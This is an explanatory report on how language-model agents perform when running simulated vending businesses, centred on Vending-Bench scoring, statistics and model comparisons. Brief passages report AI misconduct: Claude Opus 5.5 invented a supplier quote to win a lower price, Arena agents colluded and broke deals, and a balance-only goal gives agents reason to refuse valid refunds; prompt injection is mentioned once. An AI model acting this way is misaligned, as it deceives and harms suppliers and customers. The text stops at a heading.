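# How Well Language Models Manage Businesses and Command in Strategy Games, and What It Means for Giving Them Authority

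## What a management or command role demands of a model

A large language model is a program that produces text, one word or part of a word at a time. Most people know these models as chatbots that answer questions, but researchers have also given them longer jobs. Models have led armies in the video game StarCraft II. Since 2025, they have also run simulated vending machines and online stores for months of simulated time and, in a few cases, real shops with real money. These experiments matter to anyone deciding how much authority to give a model over money, people or forces. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of how a model takes actions and how a manager's or commander's work differs from the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

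### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model can only write text. To let it act, programmers connect it to tools, which are software that can send an email, look up a bank balance or place an order. The model writes a request for a tool in a fixed format, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text. An agent is a language model that does this repeatedly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper that began the current line of business simulations, describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools based on its task and what has happened so far.

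An agent running a simulated snack machine might start the day with a short report giving the date and a notice of new email. It opens the inbox, finds a supplier's price list and replies with an order for 60 cans of cola, a delivery address and the number of an account the supplier can charge. With nothing more to do, it calls a tool that ends the day. The simulation then works out what customers bought, deducts a daily fee and issues the next morning's report. The cola arrives a few days later, and the agent has to remember to have it put in the machine. A simulated year can take several thousand steps like these.

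The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and the record of past events. A model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the harness has to resend the history each time. That history has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson passed on only the latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of a year in online retail, gave every model a context budget of 128,000 tokens.

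Long runs exceed any such limit many times over, so harnesses shorten the earlier text, a step engineers call compaction. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a common form in which a model summarises the text as it nears the limit and the work continues from the summary. Fan and colleagues' harness instead deleted the oldest exchanges once the history reached 120,000 tokens, stopping when it had freed about 60,000. It did this 1,495 times over 90 runs, or about 17 times a run. Both methods lose detail, and Isabella He warns that a summary may drop something whose importance only becomes clear later. A business has many facts like this, such as the price a supplier accepted in March or the name of a supplier who never delivered.

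Agents usually preserve information that compaction would remove by writing memory notes with a tool. The harness stores these notes outside the context window. In E-Commerce Bench the notebook holds at most 20 entries, and the instructions state the deletion rule, so the agent can choose what to save. The agent still has to write notes and consult them regularly. Rereading a note puts a copy back into the window, and the harness may later delete that copy like any other text.

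A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) makes this point about long computing tasks. Backlund and Petersson kept their harness simple partly because an elaborate one might favour some models. An owner who hands over a budget is likewise trusting both the model and its harness, and a result from one harness may not hold in another.

### Five demands of a command-like role

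A command-like role is one in which a model pursues a standing goal over time by committing resources or directing people, machines or forces, without anyone approving each step. Shop managers and field commanders do very different work, but both must pursue a standing goal with delayed feedback and hidden information, deal with other parties who respond to their actions, and make commitments that cannot be undone.

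No single action completes a standing goal. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent gets a merchant account, ¥100,000 and the job of ending the year with as much money as possible. It can always do more, and doing nothing loses money because fees keep falling due. Such a goal also doesn't specify how to achieve it. In the May 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to imagine why a model would seek power to write a well-specified app, but thought that a task such as "make money" might lead to "some nefarious behavior" along the way.

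Feedback comes late and mixed with the effects of other decisions. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The agent pays for stock when it places the order. The goods reach a warehouse about three days later, and someone then has to carry them to a machine. Unsold units expire 30 or 90 days after they arrive, so a bad order can take one or three months to show up as a loss. By then the agent has made many other decisions, and compaction may have removed its reasons for the order.

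Much of the relevant information stays hidden. Shi and colleagues write the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty. At each step *t* the world has a true state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which includes cash, stock, orders on the way and customers' real demand for each product. The agent takes an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation *o*<sub>t+1</sub> of part of that state, with probability *Z*(*o*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>). The agent learns what sold but never what customers would have bought from an empty shelf, so its evidence depends on its own earlier choices. Looking things up can also take time. In E-Commerce Bench, a balance check uses 10 minutes of a 600-minute working day, and a message to suppliers uses 30.

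A model in a management or command role also has to deal with other parties who adapt to what it does. A supplier who notices that the agent always accepts the first offer can stop making concessions, and an enemy commander who has seen one attack from the north can fortify the north. Some tests have an environment that changes but doesn't adapt in this way. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), where agents work over days or weeks, the environment moves on by its own clock whether or not the agent is watching. Suppliers in E-Commerce Bench bargain over several rounds, and roughly a quarter of them are fraudulent. Fan and colleagues point out that two other shop simulations, MerchantBench and RetailBench, have no bargaining and no dishonest suppliers. A good result on either is weak evidence that a model can handle suppliers who bargain hard or try to cheat it.

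Some decisions can't be reversed, such as paying a fraudster or sending a regiment into an ambush. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Only these two mattered, but an average over all the steps would have hidden them, which is a reason to be wary of any measure that weights every step equally.

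### Tasks that end and operations that continue

Fixing a software bug makes few of these demands. The agent reads a description of the fault, finds the code responsible, edits it and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the agent finds out quickly and can try again. It has no one to bargain with, and its edits affect nothing outside its workspace until someone accepts them. The job ends when the tests pass.

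Fan and colleagues describe this contrast with two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards. Episodic tasks have an end state, and continuing tasks have none. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They observe that most long tests add more work on the way to a defined goal. In sustained operation, the designers instead fix a span of time, costs build up and conditions change whether or not the agent acts, and the result is whatever has accumulated by the end.

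A set of separate tasks does not become one long task just because it takes many hours in total. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Counting steps can also mislead, since an agent that keeps failing may use 80 operations on a job that needs 20, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. That paper defines a task as long-horizon if the outcome depends on keeping track of the situation, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors. A manager can also get better at the job while doing it, which tests made up of separate tasks cannot detect, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field.

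While a simulated business is running, the agent has no equivalent of a passed test to show that it has done enough. The distinction from tasks with tests is not absolute, though, because the simulation ends after 180 or 365 days, and software can compute the final balance as reliably as it can run a set of tests.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence comes from simulated businesses, of which Vending-Bench is the best known, because researchers can run different models through the same simulated year and compare the outcomes. Strategy games and crisis simulations are closer to military command. In StarCraft II, the agent fights an opponent in real time, and in a crisis simulation it plays a leader who must decide whether to escalate. Tests in real shops are rare, and researchers can't repeat them under identical conditions, but they expose a model to customers and costs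 that no designer chose.

### Why coherence looked like the missing piece

By early 2025 models could answer very hard questions, yet they had not become the digital co-workers that many had expected. To explain this, Backlund and Petersson cited Schulman's idea that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep to a goal and a correct picture of the situation over thousands of steps. They therefore tested models on running a vending machine business. Each task is easy, so if an agent fails after months of simulated trading, the difficulty of any one decision is an unlikely explanation.

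In the interview, Schulman was more guarded than the citation suggests. Patel proposed that models might already match the smartest people word by word and fall short because they lose coherence after five minutes. Schulman agreed that progress on long tasks "might go quite far", but he expected other weaknesses to remain and suggested that human experts might have better taste or deal better with ambiguity. If he is right, coherence is one obstacle among several, and the others directly affect management, where instructions are rarely complete.

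Models have since learned to carry out long pieces of software work. METR measures this by timing human experts on a set of tasks and fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the experts took. It then reports the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave this length as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the version released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer tasks in November. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

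METR cautions that its time-horizon figure describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone, so it does not show that a model can be left to run a shop for a week. METR's main suite consists mostly of software tasks, each self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. Most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An owner cannot discard a bad purchase the way a developer can discard a failed patch, so a role with irreversible commitments calls for much higher reliability than the figure's 50 per cent threshold. METR also publishes an 80 per cent figure, but says it would need many more tasks to produce one for 99 per cent.

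Some direct evidence also suggests that models are worse at judgement than at work that can be easily checked. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on the November update, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models are still improving at this kind of task. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Training may partly explain the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Profit on a stock order is easy to define but slow to confirm, so a model's record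 in software is a poor guide to how well it will order stock.

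## How Vending-Bench turns a year of decisions into a bank balance

Andon Labs, the AI testing company founded by Backlund and Petersson, released the first version of Vending-Bench with their paper in February 2025. A second version, with a longer simulation and less cooperative suppliers, replaced it in November 2025. In both, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine and has to make money. Both score the agent's whole run as a single dollar amount, so interpreting a result requires knowing which decisions affect that amount and by how much.

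### From $500 to a stocked machine

The location costs $2 a day, or $730 over a year. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. In version 2, the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row.

The agent has to find its own suppliers. It searches the internet for products that suit a vending machine and for wholesalers near its address, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. In the 2025 version, an email gets a reply only if the address belongs to a real wholesaler. The simulation uses Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look up what that company sells. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes the supplier's reply based on the results.

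Orders also go by email. The goods are delivered to a storage room, and the main agent gets an email when they arrive. Backlund and Petersson wanted to imitate a digital manager who depends on people or robots for physical work, so they had a sub-agent handle the machine. The sub-agent moves goods from storage into the slots, sets the prices, collects the cash and counts the stock in the machine. The main agent gives it written instructions and can later ask it what it did. If the main agent orders a restock before the delivery has arrived, the sub-agent reports an error, and the main agent has to work out why. Version 2 also provides tools for moving goods between storage and the machine.

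The original machine has four rows of three slots, with two rows for small items and two for large ones. Each action takes from five minutes to five hours of simulated time, depending on the tool, which limits how much searching, writing and checking the model can do in a day.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the opening balance and the daily fee, using a small model, GPT-4o mini, with five runs for each setting. Starting with $100 instead of $500, the model sold far fewer items because it had less time to place an order before the fees used up its money. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, the point at which the fee alone would have used up $500. Removing the fee didn't raise sales. The model seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next, as if it had needed the fee to prompt it to act. These trials tested only one weak model, but they show that a result can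 depend on the starting conditions as well as on the agent's skill.

### How the simulation calculates sales

In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o generates three numbers for each product, which the simulation stores and uses as the starting point for calculating daily sales. The reference price is the product's normal price. Base sales are the number of units that would sell at that price on an ordinary day. Price elasticity measures how strongly customers react to a different price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a price 10 per cent higher cuts sales by 15 per cent.

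Backlund and Petersson describe the price step in words. The simplest formula that fits their description is

expected sales = *B* × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *R*) / *R*)

where *B* is base sales, *e* the elasticity, *p* the agent's price and *R* the reference price.

In an invented example, a can of cola has base sales of 6 cans a day, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5, and each can costs the agent $1.00. At $2.00, the agent makes $6.00 a day before the machine fee. If it raises the price by 25 per cent to $2.50, sales fall by 37.5 per cent to 3.75 cans. Each can now earns $1.50, so the daily profit falls to $5.63. With an elasticity of −1, sales would fall only to 4.5 cans and profit would rise to $6.75. The table extends the example to other prices.

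| Price | Cans sold, elasticity −1.5 | Daily profit | Cans sold, elasticity −1 | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6.00 | $6.00 | 6.00 | $6.00 |
| $2.20 | 5.10 | $6.12 | 5.40 | $6.48 |
| $2.50 | 3.75 | $5.63 | 4.50 | $6.75 |
| $3.00 | 1.50 | $3.00 | 3.00 | $6.00 |

So whether a price rise increases profit depends on the elasticity, which the agent never sees. In this example, a badly chosen price can halve the profit, but fine-tuning a sensible one adds little. With an elasticity of −1.5, the best price, about $2.17, earns only 12 cents a day more than $2.00. An agent can gain much more by bargaining well, since buying the can for $0.50 instead of $1.00 would add $3.00 a day at the same selling price.

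The simulation then adjusts the figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather, so that a sunny weekend in June brings more customers than a rainy Monday in February. Another multiplier raises sales when the machine offers a good variety of products and lowers them, by at most 50 per cent, when it offers too many. Finally, the software adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and limits sales to the stock in the machine. Sales in Version 2 also depend on the weekday, season, weather and price.

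These adjustments make the elasticity hard to learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the February Monday multiplies sales by 0.6 and the June weekend by 1.6. The agent sells about 4 cans at $2.00 on the Monday and 6 at $2.50 on a June weekend day. If it compared only those two days, it would conclude that customers buy more when the price goes up, even though, at an elasticity of −1.5, the higher price cut that day's sales by more than a third. Days when the slot ran empty would also mislead it.

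To learn from its own sales, the agent has to compare periods with similar conditions. It might keep a slot full and charge one price for a week or two and another for the next, while leaving the rest of the range alone. It also has to note the results before compaction removes them. Those results stay useful over a long run because the stored values for a product don't change, so an elasticity estimated in spring still holds in autumn. Because GPT-4o invented the reference prices, another model's general knowledge of what a can of cola costs is probably a fair starting point.

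Some of this learning happened even in 2025. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked remaining stock and average daily sales, and noted that Red Bull sold 6 to 7 units on an average day and 8 to 10 at weekends. The one human tested for comparison didn't notice this pattern. But Backlund and Petersson don't describe the model running a controlled price trial, and noticing a weekend peak is easier than estimating how sales respond to price.

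### What version 2 changed

The first version of Vending-Bench stopped a run after 2,000 messages, so agents that did more each day had fewer days in which to sell. The longest-lasting of the main models Backlund and Petersson tested, o3-mini, reached day 222. Under the current rules, set out on Andon Labs' web page *Vending-Bench 2*, every agent gets a full year unless it goes bankrupt, however many messages it uses. A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average in that time.

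The suppliers changed more. Andon had meanwhile put models in charge of some real vending machines, and it used that experience to make the simulation messier. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or using bait-and-switch tactics, where they attract it with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so accepting their first quote is costly too. To recognise an inflated price, the agent must ask several wholesalers for quotes and remember them for comparison.

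The price differences can be large relative to the margin on a snack. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda while a second supplier agreed to charge $1.00. Opus got the lower price dishonestly, by inventing a quote. For a product that sells 6 units a day, saving 35 cents a unit is worth $2.10 a day, which is more than the machine's daily fee.

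Even a good supplier may deliver late or go out of business. An agent with one supplier and little stock can then run out of goods to sell while it looks for another. It can protect itself by holding spare stock or keeping a second supplier in reserve, but spare stock ties up cash, and finding a second supplier takes time. In the first version, an agent could find the cheapest reliable wholesaler once and keep using it, but in version 2 it has to keep checking that its choice still works.

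Customers can write at any time to demand refunds. A $2.00 refund on one can of the invented cola uses up the profit on two others. Each refund lowers the score, and the rules Andon Labs lists include no reward for satisfying customers to offset this. An agent that aims only to maximize its balance therefore has a reason to refuse even a justified claim.

Version 2 provides better planning tools to help with the extra complexity. The original agent had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning. Andon added a proper note-taking system and reminders. An agent can set a reminder in March to check in April whether a late order has arrived, without keeping the task in its context window until then.

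Hostile suppliers also change what a low score means. Each task in the first version was meant to be easy, but spotting a dishonest wholesaler and bargaining with a stubborn one take skill, so an agent could stay organised all year and still finish with little money because it overpaid. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes the test as a measure of reliability over long periods, but the balance also reflects commercial skill. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and obtain goods at good prices. Steady tool use is a sign of coherence, while getting good prices depends at least partly on bargaining. Both matter to an employer, but weaknesses in them call for different remedies. Better notes might help an agent that forgets its orders without helping one that believes every quote.

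The summary of a 2026 talk at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, presents Vending-Bench as a way to find out whether training on software also gives an agent commercial skills. In the test, an agent that has learned to write code for hours still has to find suppliers, negotiate, understand demand and set prices.

### Counting only money in the bank

The first version scored net worth, which was the sum of the agent's cash, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. Version 2 counts only the bank balance at the end of the year.

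Net worth and money balance reward different behaviour. If an agent has $500 and spends $300 of it on snacks the day before the run ends, its money balance falls to $200 but its net worth stays at $500, because the snacks count at what they cost. Under net worth, even goods that nobody will buy count as much as the cash spent on them. Backlund and Petersson saw a case close to this in the run with the highest net worth, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. Among the ten runs of the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

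Counting only cash avoids inflating the score that way, but it introduces a deadline. A sensible agent runs its stock down in the last weeks and stops ordering once new goods could no longer arrive and sell in time. It should also collect the cash from the machine, since card payments reach the account within a day but coins and notes don't count until they are collected. A real owner wouldn't want a manager to let stock run out at the end of every year, so the final weeks of a good run are a poor model of how to manage a business that will continue.

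The balance also leaves out the fees for using the model, which Andon Labs puts at $104 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is more than the business's starting capital.

Version 2 sets out the scoring in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start. The agent plays Charles Paxton, an autonomous AI agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will provide no further help. The agent's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance". At the end of the year it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and unrealised profits do not count.

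People discussing runs from 2026 have also quoted a blunter instruction, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", which may come from another part of the prompt or a different version. The difference matters when judging an agent's honesty from its emails, because "whatever it takes" comes closer to permitting dishonesty. Neither instruction limits the means the agent may use. An employer who gave a human manager the same orders would normally rely on law, custom and the manager's conscience to set those limits.

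Epoch AI reports each model's headline result as the average of five runs. Andon sometimes uses more runs, such as in September 2026, when it ran three new models six times each.

### Several machines at one location

In version 2, a single agent bargains with suppliers but has no rivals. Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having each model manage its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and make payments. They may cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually, so a rival's profit doesn't raise an agent's score unless some of it comes back in a trade.

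Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 round in which three models ran vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and wrote to each other under pseudonyms. According to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but not which model was behind which name. They could also email their "management", for example to complain about a competitor, but it only acknowledged each report and never intervened.

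Competition makes demand far more sensitive to price. When the invented cola has no competitor, raising its price by one cent would reduce sales by less than 1 per cent. In the July round, Сизов reports, one agent sold water at $2.14 while another charged $2.15, and the more expensive machine's water sales fell to zero overnight. The bottles had cost $1.50 each, so the cheaper seller took its rival's customers by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin.

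Economists call this pattern Bertrand competition. When customers see two products as identical and buy the cheaper one, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, and repeated cuts push the price down towards cost. An agent can try to avoid this by stocking something its rivals lack or by finding a cheaper supplier. It can also try to agree on a minimum price with its rivals, which would raise everyone's margins at the customers' expense. Unlike the solo version, Arena therefore tests strategy against opponents who adapt, and it also gives agents an incentive to collude.

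A model's Arena balance depends on its competitors. Andon Labs had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 compete in four games, and GPT-6 Sol earned about $3,900 less on average than it had alone. It might have done better against weaker or more cooperative opponents. Results from different groups of competitors are therefore not directly comparable, and four games is a small sample when each agent's choices affect the others'.

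### Where the $63,000 estimate comes from

A bank balance has no natural maximum, so you can't tell from a score alone how much better an agent could have done. For scale, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212. Andon rounds this up to $63,000, perhaps because it includes the $500 starting balance, which brings the total to $62,712.

To estimate the daily amount, Andon took the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos, and assumed that a good negotiator could buy it at half price. For the number of days, it assumed that a capable person could work out the best way to stock the machine by analysing 60 days of sales. The calculation counts no profit from the 63 days it leaves out.

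Spread across the original machine's twelve slots, $206 a day is about $17 per slot, nearly three times what the hypothetical can of cola earned. A large, higher-priced bag of crisps might earn that much, especially if bought at half the usual cost. But the estimate relies heavily on that discount, which depends on how readily the simulated suppliers lower their prices. It also assumes 302 equally good days, with no late deliveries, supplier failures or refunds. The estimate is cautious in other ways, because real vending machines can sell goods far more valuable than crisps and a competent trader would earn something in the first two months.

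The $63,000 is a calculation of what a strategy could earn, and nobody earned it by playing. Epoch AI describes it as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The figure roughly suggests that much more money can be made in the simulation than the models have made, but it doesn't show that a human manager would make it.

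## Reading the vending scores: size, spread and ceiling

The best score on Vending-Bench 2 tripled in the test's first year. But each score is the average of only a handful of runs, and two runs by the same model can end thousands of dollars apart. Before using the ranking to choose a model, a business owner needs to know which differences in score are too large to be luck, and how much money a competent manager would have made.

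### Scores from February 2025 to November 2026

In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini came second with $907. The other seven models each averaged less than $600, and four of them finished, on average, below the $500 they started with.

Sonnet's average combines very different results. Backlund and Petersson report that it increased its net worth in only three of five runs, and its worst run ended at $476. The two unsuccessful runs must therefore have finished between $476 and the initial $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,375. An owner who hired Sonnet for a single run might have got a thriving business or one that failed to grow.

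Version 2 scores count only cash and cover a full year, so they can't be compared with these. When version 2 launched, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with $5,478, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. The leader has changed several times since.

| Date | Leading model | Average balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
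| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The November figure comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item that reports Andon's table from mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, a balance that would have put it sixth in late September. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for its goods.

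Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-holders and finds that the best score has risen by $822 a month. A separate line for Chinese models rises by $1,047 a month, so Andon projects that they will take the lead in October 2027. That date deserves little weight because it depends on a small difference between two slopes, each fitted to a few noisy averages. The overall rise is much more certain, since the $11,000 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon is several times larger than any margin of error in Andon's September top ten.

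### Testing whether one model beat another

Neighbouring places in the table are harder to separate. In September, Andon listed Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074, with no label beside the scores to explain the ± figure. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how far individual runs typically fall from their average. Or it could be a standard error, which describes how far the average itself would typically move if Andon repeated the whole set of runs. The standard error is the smaller of the two, because good and bad runs partly cancel out in an average:

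standard error = standard deviation / √*n*

where *n* is the number of runs. To compare two models, divide the gap between their averages by the standard error of that gap:

standard error of the gap = √(*SE*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *SE*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is $4,333. If the ± figures are standard deviations from five runs, the models' standard errors are $480 and $936, and the standard error of the gap is $1,052. The lead is 4.1 times that, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. If the ± figures are already standard errors, the standard error of the gap is $2,353. The lead is then only 1.8 standard errors, a gap that two equally good models would produce about one time in nine.

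Statisticians often treat a gap of at least two standard errors as unlikely to be due to luck. With only five runs per model, the spread is a rough estimate, so the usual test (Welch's t-test) requires a gap of 2.3 to 2.5 standard errors. The table shows the results of this test for four pairs from the September ranking.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation | Standard errors, if ± is a standard error |
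|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 | $4,578 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,919 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The standard deviation is more likely, because Backlund and Petersson used ± 1 standard deviation of the five runs in their 2025 charts and Andon has probably kept the convention. If so, Astra was clearly ahead of Opus 5. But this is an inference from an older paper, and a label on the leaderboard would settle the question.

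The number of runs is also slightly uncertain. The leaderboard gives an "average across 5 runs", but a chart in Andon Labs' September post shows the same scores for Astra and Opus 5 under the caption "average of six runs per model". The post's text mentions six runs only for the three new models. Six runs would raise Astra's lead from 4.1 to 4.5 standard errors if ± is a standard deviation and leave it at 1.8 if ± is a standard error, so the number of runs matters much less than the meaning of ±.

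Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are indistinguishable on either reading. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) correctly reported Opus 5's average as a record, but it beat the old record by only $245. Even on the more favourable reading, Andon would need about 385 runs of each model to show that a gap of that size was real. A one-year run with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, and at that rate the runs would cost more than $180,000 per model.

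Several claims about newer models are weaker than they sound. Andon's September post gives no ± for these models, so checking the claims requires assuming the spread of a similar model. Andon calls GPT-6 Sol, at $14,428, "second only to GPT-6 Astra", but if Sol's runs varied as much as Astra's, the gap is at most 1.7 standard errors. Andon also says that Opus 5.5, at $9,235, made less than Opus 5. If both models had Opus 5's spread, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so Opus 5.5 may be no worse. Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over Astra is about 1.4 standard errors. But GPT-6 Sol's $4,809 improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol passes the test on either reading of ±.

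The top score in a long table also likely reflects some luck. Andon's September table listed 63 models, and when many models are similar, the leader will often be one whose few runs happened to go well. If Andon ran the leader again, its average would more likely fall than rise.

An owner who hires an agent for a year gets one run, so the variation between runs matters as much as the average. A typical year with Opus 5 ends between about $9,100 and $13,300 if ± is a standard deviation, or between about $6,500 and $15,900 if it is a standard error. The original paper reported each model's worst run, which would be more useful here, but the version 2 table omits it.

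Andon lets readers switch the table to a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Suppose one model earned $10,000 in each of five runs, while another earned $12,400 in four and $400 in the fifth. Both have an ordinary average of $10,000, but the second model's geometric mean is only about $6,240. The geometric-mean ranking is the better one to check first for an owner who couldn't survive one very bad year.

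The fee for running a model can matter more than its rank. Astra costs $706 more than GPT-6 Sol to run for a simulated year, which cancels about two-thirds of Astra's $1,087 lead. An owner who chose Astra would certainly pay the higher fee, but the lead may not be real.

### When a more capable model earns less

Most record-holders were new models when they took the lead, which suggests that general progress in AI also improves vending scores. But two of Anthropic's models in 2026 broke this pattern. Opus 4.8 succeeded Opus 4.7 in May. The blogger thezvi reviewed its results on other tests in *Claude Opus 4.8* and placed it midway between Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model. It ranked first on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, and its main advantage over Opus 4.7 was greater consistency.

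Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it lost far more money to fraudulent suppliers, bargained badly and often left its machine mostly empty.

The result surprised Andon, so it repeated the test with a different reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Opus 4.8 did much better on "High" than on "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. On Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did on High, or as Opus 4.7 did on Max. The extra text filled the context window sooner, so the harness compacted the history more than twice as often. Andon hypothesizes that the model thought longer about each decision but remembered less of what had happened before.

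The token and compaction counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the extra reasoning could have lowered scores in other ways, for example by leading the model to bad plans. Andon could test it by giving the Max runs a larger context window, so that they compacted no more often than the High runs. If the scores recovered, that would mean memory was the problem.

Whatever the cause, the ranking depends on a setting that the user chooses. On its release page, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic lists High as the default effort level and describes it as the best overall balance of quality and user experience. A business that kept the default would therefore have got a better shop manager than the Max result suggested. An owner should test a model with the effort level and memory limits it will have on the job.

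The weakness against fraudulent suppliers may have a different cause. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where models act as agents, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. It says its safeguards close the gap in practice. A post on X, listed on the link-collecting site Backlist, argues that this weakness helps explain the vending result. A model that too readily follows instructions in a document may also too readily believe a supplier's email, although nobody has tested that connection directly. Most coding tests don't include anyone trying to cheat the model, so they could easily miss this weakness.

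Claude Fable 5, which Andon tested in June, doesn't fit the memory explanation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it scored below Opus 4.7 at every effort level, and the level made little difference. In the same month it set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon test, in which models draw floor plans from photographs. It also led by 20 points on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test (*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026). On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work, Fable 5 scored 45.0 per cent ± 4.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 42.5 ± 4.0, a gap too small to show that either is better.

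Part of the difference may come from the length of the tests. Fable 5 took an average of 22.6 steps in the APEX-Agents tasks. A slide from the AI Engineer talk lists Vending-Bench 2 and its Arena version at 2,000 turns, and the other tests at 175 or fewer. A small bad habit, such as accepting the first quote, does little damage in a 20-step task, but over a year of trading it can cost money on every order. Other tests can also reward a model for working hard on a single problem, while a shop manager has to keep hundreds of small decisions consistent.

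Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422 in September 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had made ten months earlier. Fable 5.2 did much better in November, making $9,628, but that was still less than the $10,937 Opus 4.7 had made. So it isn't safe to choose a newer or more expensive model for a management job without testing it on that kind of work.

### What counts as a good balance

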